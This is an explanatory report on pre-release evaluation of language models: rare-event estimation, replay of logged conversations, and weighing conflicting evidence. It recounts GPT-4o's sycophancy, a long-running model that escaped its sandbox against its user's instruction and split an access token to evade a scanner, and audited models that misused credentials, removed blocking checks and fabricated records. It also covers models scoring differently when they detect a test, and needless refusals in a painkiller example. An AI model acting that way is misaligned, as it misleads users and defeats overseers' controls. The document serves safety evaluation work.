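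Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present RARETRAP, which needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with random prompts, keeps the most extreme tenth, makes small changes to those prompts to find others at least as extreme, and again keeps the top tenth. If 40% of the prompts cross the final threshold after three such stages, the estimated probability is

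0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004.

As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open models. They also applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only for one of the two behaviours they studied.

The behaviours were writing far too much and repeating the same text. Both come in degrees, and the method requires this because there would otherwise be no way to tell which prompts are getting closer to the threshold. Applying the method to delusions would therefore require a grader that scores how strongly a reply supports a delusion, rather than one that answers only yes or no.

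The larger problem for a replay is that RARETRAP makes its prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens that few users would ever write. Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment. These probabilities can help a developer compare two candidates under identical conditions, but they can't replace a forecast of how often a behaviour will occur per 100,000 real replies.

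### Failures that no old conversation prompts

All of these methods make better use of prompts that a developer already has or generates artificially. None of them solves the problem of the new email tool, because no old prefix contains a request to use it. Oversampling can't select a conversation that isn't in the log. Extrapolation from known prompts relies on future prompts coming from the same source. A less safe version of the model fails more often on old prefixes, but it still never receives a request to send an email.

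Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even these techniques would be insufficient if a new ability brings risks that old prefixes don't sufficiently elicit. This problem has already arisen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new failures in a model built for long tasks, which existing tests hadn't caught before internal use began. Even if a developer has replayed millions of other conversations, N in the rule of three is zero for conversations of this new kind, so the failure rate in them could be anything up to 100%.

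## What should decide when a replay and other evidence disagree?

Each kind of evidence should be used to judge only what it measures. A good replay result shouldn't outweigh a confirmed example of severe harm, and users' approval shouldn't outweigh a replay in which more replies break the norm. OpenAI has described two episodes in which its pre-release tests gave the wrong impression, the first because it trusted a misleading measurement and the second because it had no test for the failure.

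### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had conflicting evidence before the release:

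| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, but none of the release checks tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI sided with the users and overruled the testers, which it later called the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) considered overruling the testers the biggest mistake of the episode. One vague doubt is easy to dismiss when so many scores are good. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and admits that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky.

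The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test measured those same ratings. A model trained to get good ratings will probably get them in a test too, whether or not its replies are good for people.

OpenAI doesn't list replay among its checks at the time. A replay with a grader for sycophancy would probably have caught the change. If the share of sycophantic replies had risen from 2% to 4%, about 1,100 replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase. But someone would have had to decide to measure sycophancy. An open-ended audit might have found the problem without being told to look for it, if the auditing model treated flattery as a fault. A judge that picks the better of two replies might have picked the flattering one, as the users did.

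A replay of single replies would still have missed part of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse. To reproduce that, a replay would have to restore what ChatGPT remembered about each user, including the many personal details that de-identification removes.

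OpenAI could have based a replay on the testers' doubts. It could have asked the testers for examples of replies that felt off, written a grader from those examples, and applied it to replies from both versions. If the grader had found a difference, OpenAI would have had a measure of the problem. If not, it would have had some reason to think the doubts were a matter of taste.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It then promised to block releases over behaviour problems, including deception and personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates. Giving testers' qualitative judgments this much influence is sensible when the possible harm is serious, but it will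 hold up many releases if testers object to most updates. A developer could record their objections and check later how many were right.

### The long-running model of 2026

The second episode concerns the model built for long tasks, whose new failures OpenAI saw only in limited internal use. In one case, it was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and submitted the results publicly.

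In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two fragments and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The Indian Express reports that the model didn't explicitly mention its attempts to gain access. But OpenAI states that the model openly described its purpose, both in comments to the user and in its reasoning, so a grader that read either could have caught the workaround.

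The old sessions may well have contained suitable starting points for a replay to test for these failures before internal use, since earlier models had also run into sandbox restrictions. However, a replay of one action might have shown only a harmless-looking first step. A longer replay would have needed a tool simulator, which can't reproduce a security hole that nobody knows about and so would probably have kept blocking the model. The developer could still have seen the model repeatedly try to escape, so a norm against such attempts is easier to test by replay than one against successful escapes.

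OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new adversarial tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running. A developer should decide in advance whether to grade such an action by its outcome or by what it would have done.

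This kind of replay tests a repair on known failures but doesn't measure how common they are. It also needs a comparison because, as OpenAI points out, a model doesn't repeat every action when it runs again. Suppose a developer picks ten sessions because the model misbehaved in them, and the behaviour recurs in 60% of reruns. A second run would show about six failures even if the developer had changed nothing, which could look like a 40% improvement. The developer can avoid this mistake by rerunning the sessions both with and without the new safeguards.

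OpenAI restored limited access after these tests. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

### How OpenAI combines its methods

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company's different kinds of evidence fit together. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment after public release.

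OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) divides the evidence into fixed tests, observation during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. It places replay under observation, alongside monitoring of training and internal use. This is reasonable because the prefixes come from real use.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare models and detect regressions. In the audits, AI agents search for failures using large amounts of computing power. They found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine adds that the audits' results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. OpenAI considers the three kinds of evidence together more convincing than any one alone, but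 its view doesn't settle which to believe when they conflict.

Infobae reports that in November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a fixed test of respect for warnings and in similar situations in de-identified Codex logs. All six did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning often mentioned that they were in a test, but many misidentified its purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified it as a test of respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it identified the goal as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material.

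A developer relying on that test could have rejected a model that behaved much better with users. The comparison is limited because Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests to real situations only approximately and studied just six models. Still, when a fixed test and a replay disagree, a developer can check how the candidate interpreted the purpose of each.

More outside evidence about OpenAI's tests may soon be available. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 13, 2026), from the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff would work at OpenAI. They planned to examine how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and to publish what they learned.

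### Practice at other companies

Other companies have published different ways of combining simulated and real evidence. Anthropic's replays of conversations about suicide and self-harm, described earlier, measure how well a model recovers when a conversation has started badly. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic used simulated high-stakes situations to learn what harmful actions the models might attempt, not how likely the opportunity was to arise in real use. Neither test measures how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary traffic, so a developer couldn't use either to contradict a replay's forecast.

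The digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents in simulated conversations to find faults and improve them before customers use them, but it bases deployment decisions on results with real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated runs takes less than ten minutes, and that the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Relying on live results suits a service where most bad replies can be corrected and outcomes are common enough to measure, which is not the case for a norm on self-harm.

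### Deciding before the results arrive

A developer that chooses its standards after seeing the results can justify almost any decision. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *When the best model stops being the best*, recommends declaring a tolerance for each use before changing models. A developer revising a norm could likewise set a stop threshold in advance, a forecast failure rate above which it won't release the revision.

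The threshold should be lower than the failure rate the developer will accept in real use, because some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less than half the real rate. If the developer will accept 30 failures per 100,000 replies, a threshold of 15 would be more cautious than one of 30, but it would also block some acceptable revisions, such as one with an accurate forecast of 20. If the released model already fails 40 times per 100,000, blocking that revision would leave users with a worse model. The developer should therefore state in advance how much better than the released model a candidate must be to justify an exception.

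It can also plan for conflicts between the replay and other evidence:

| Replay | Other evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Few failures | Adversarial testers provoke a severe failure | Hold the release, because the failure may be too rare for the replay to show |
| Few failures | Experts dislike the replies but no category covers the problem | Collect examples, write a grader and apply it to the stored replies |
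| More failures | Users in an A/B test prefer the new version | Hold the release and have experts read the new failures |
| More failures | A fixed test shows improvement | Check the grader and the replay setting, and look for signs that the candidate misunderstood either test |

Experts should read replies even when the numbers agree, without knowing which version wrote which reply. They could read every pair of replies where the grader's label changed, plus a random sample of pairs where the meaning changed but the label didn't. If they find no new fault in a sample of 150, up to 2% of such pairs could still have one, by the rule of three. A sample that size is too small to rule out a rare danger, but it would have been enough to expose something as common as GPT-4o's flattery.

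The developer can put its thresholds, evidence and reasons into one document. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. A document for one revised norm could be much shorter.

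### Fewer harmful replies, more needless refusals

In an invented example, a developer wants its chatbot to be more careful with questions about painkiller doses, because it has sometimes helped people who showed signs of planning an overdose. Under the first draft of the revised norm, the model should decline questions about maximum doses. The developer replays 500,000 random prefixes under both the old norm and the draft. Harmful replies fall from 30 to 12, but needless refusals rise from 150 to 900.

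The draft prevents 18 harmful replies but causes 750 extra refusals, about 42 for each harmful reply prevented. The developer decided before the replay that one harmful reply is as bad as 100 needless refusals, so the draft seems clearly worthwhile.

Doctors then read the refusals. Most had annoyed someone, such as a student writing an essay. But 60 went to people with an urgent and legitimate question, such as a parent at night with a feverish child, who might guess the dose if the chatbot won't help. The developer's rule, also set in advance, counts refusing an urgent question as 20 ordinary refusals. A second draft tells the model to give the dose on the package and the number of a poison helpline, and to hold back only when the conversation shows signs of risk.

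| | Old version | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies (weight 100) | 30 | 12 | 15 |
| Urgent needless refusals (weight 20) | 0 | 60 | 5 |
| Ordinary needless refusals (weight 1) | 150 | 840 | 350 |
| Weighted total | 3,150 | 3,240 | 1,950 |

The first draft is now slightly worse than the old version, and the second is much better than both. If the developer had only minimised harmful replies, it would have chosen the first draft.

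The weights are moral judgments, and people will disagree about them. The developer can show how much the decision depends on them by working out the weights at which it would change. The first draft would beat the old version if a harmful reply counted as more than 105 ordinary refusals, so its rejection at 100 is narrow. The second draft beats the first unless a harmful reply counts as more than about 530 ordinary refusals, because it allows three more harmful replies but avoids the equivalent of 1,590 ordinary refusals.

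The second draft prevents 15 harmful replies in this sample, but some of that difference could be due to chance. Its extra refusals are as bad as three harmful replies, so the draft is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three. If the two versions failed on entirely different prefixes, the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 28 harmful replies prevented, so the draft might not be worthwhile. If all 15 remaining failures were on prefixes where the old version also failed, the interval would run from about 7 to 23, and the draft would be worthwhile across the whole interval. The developer should also repeat the comparison on new prefixes, since it wrote the second draft after studying the first draft's mistakes.

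### Releasing to a few users first

A limited release can then show what the replay couldn't, including whether people who get a refusal rephrase, leave or complain. It works best for common effects. In the example, needless refusals would rise from 30 to 71 per 100,000 replies. A limited release with about 47,000 replies from each version would have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, and one or two of the new version's replies would be harmful. Confirming that harmful replies had halved would take about 780,000 replies from each version. The developer should therefore use the limited release to decide about the refusals and keep relying mainly on the replay for the harmful replies.

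The developer also needs a stop threshold for the trial and someone with authority to apply it. If the limit is 100 needless refusals per 100,000 replies, the developer could pause the trial once experts confirm more than 47 among the first 47,000. A single confirmed reply that helped someone plan an overdose shouldn't automatically end the trial, because the old version gives such replies twice as often. But someone should read the reply within hours and check whether the new norm caused it.

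Both of OpenAI's episodes show the limits of a rollback. The company took about five days from the start of the GPT-4o release to restore the old version. After the long-running model posted its results on GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A limited release is therefore better suited to testing whether a new tone annoys people than to testing a norm where one bad reply could cause permanent harm.
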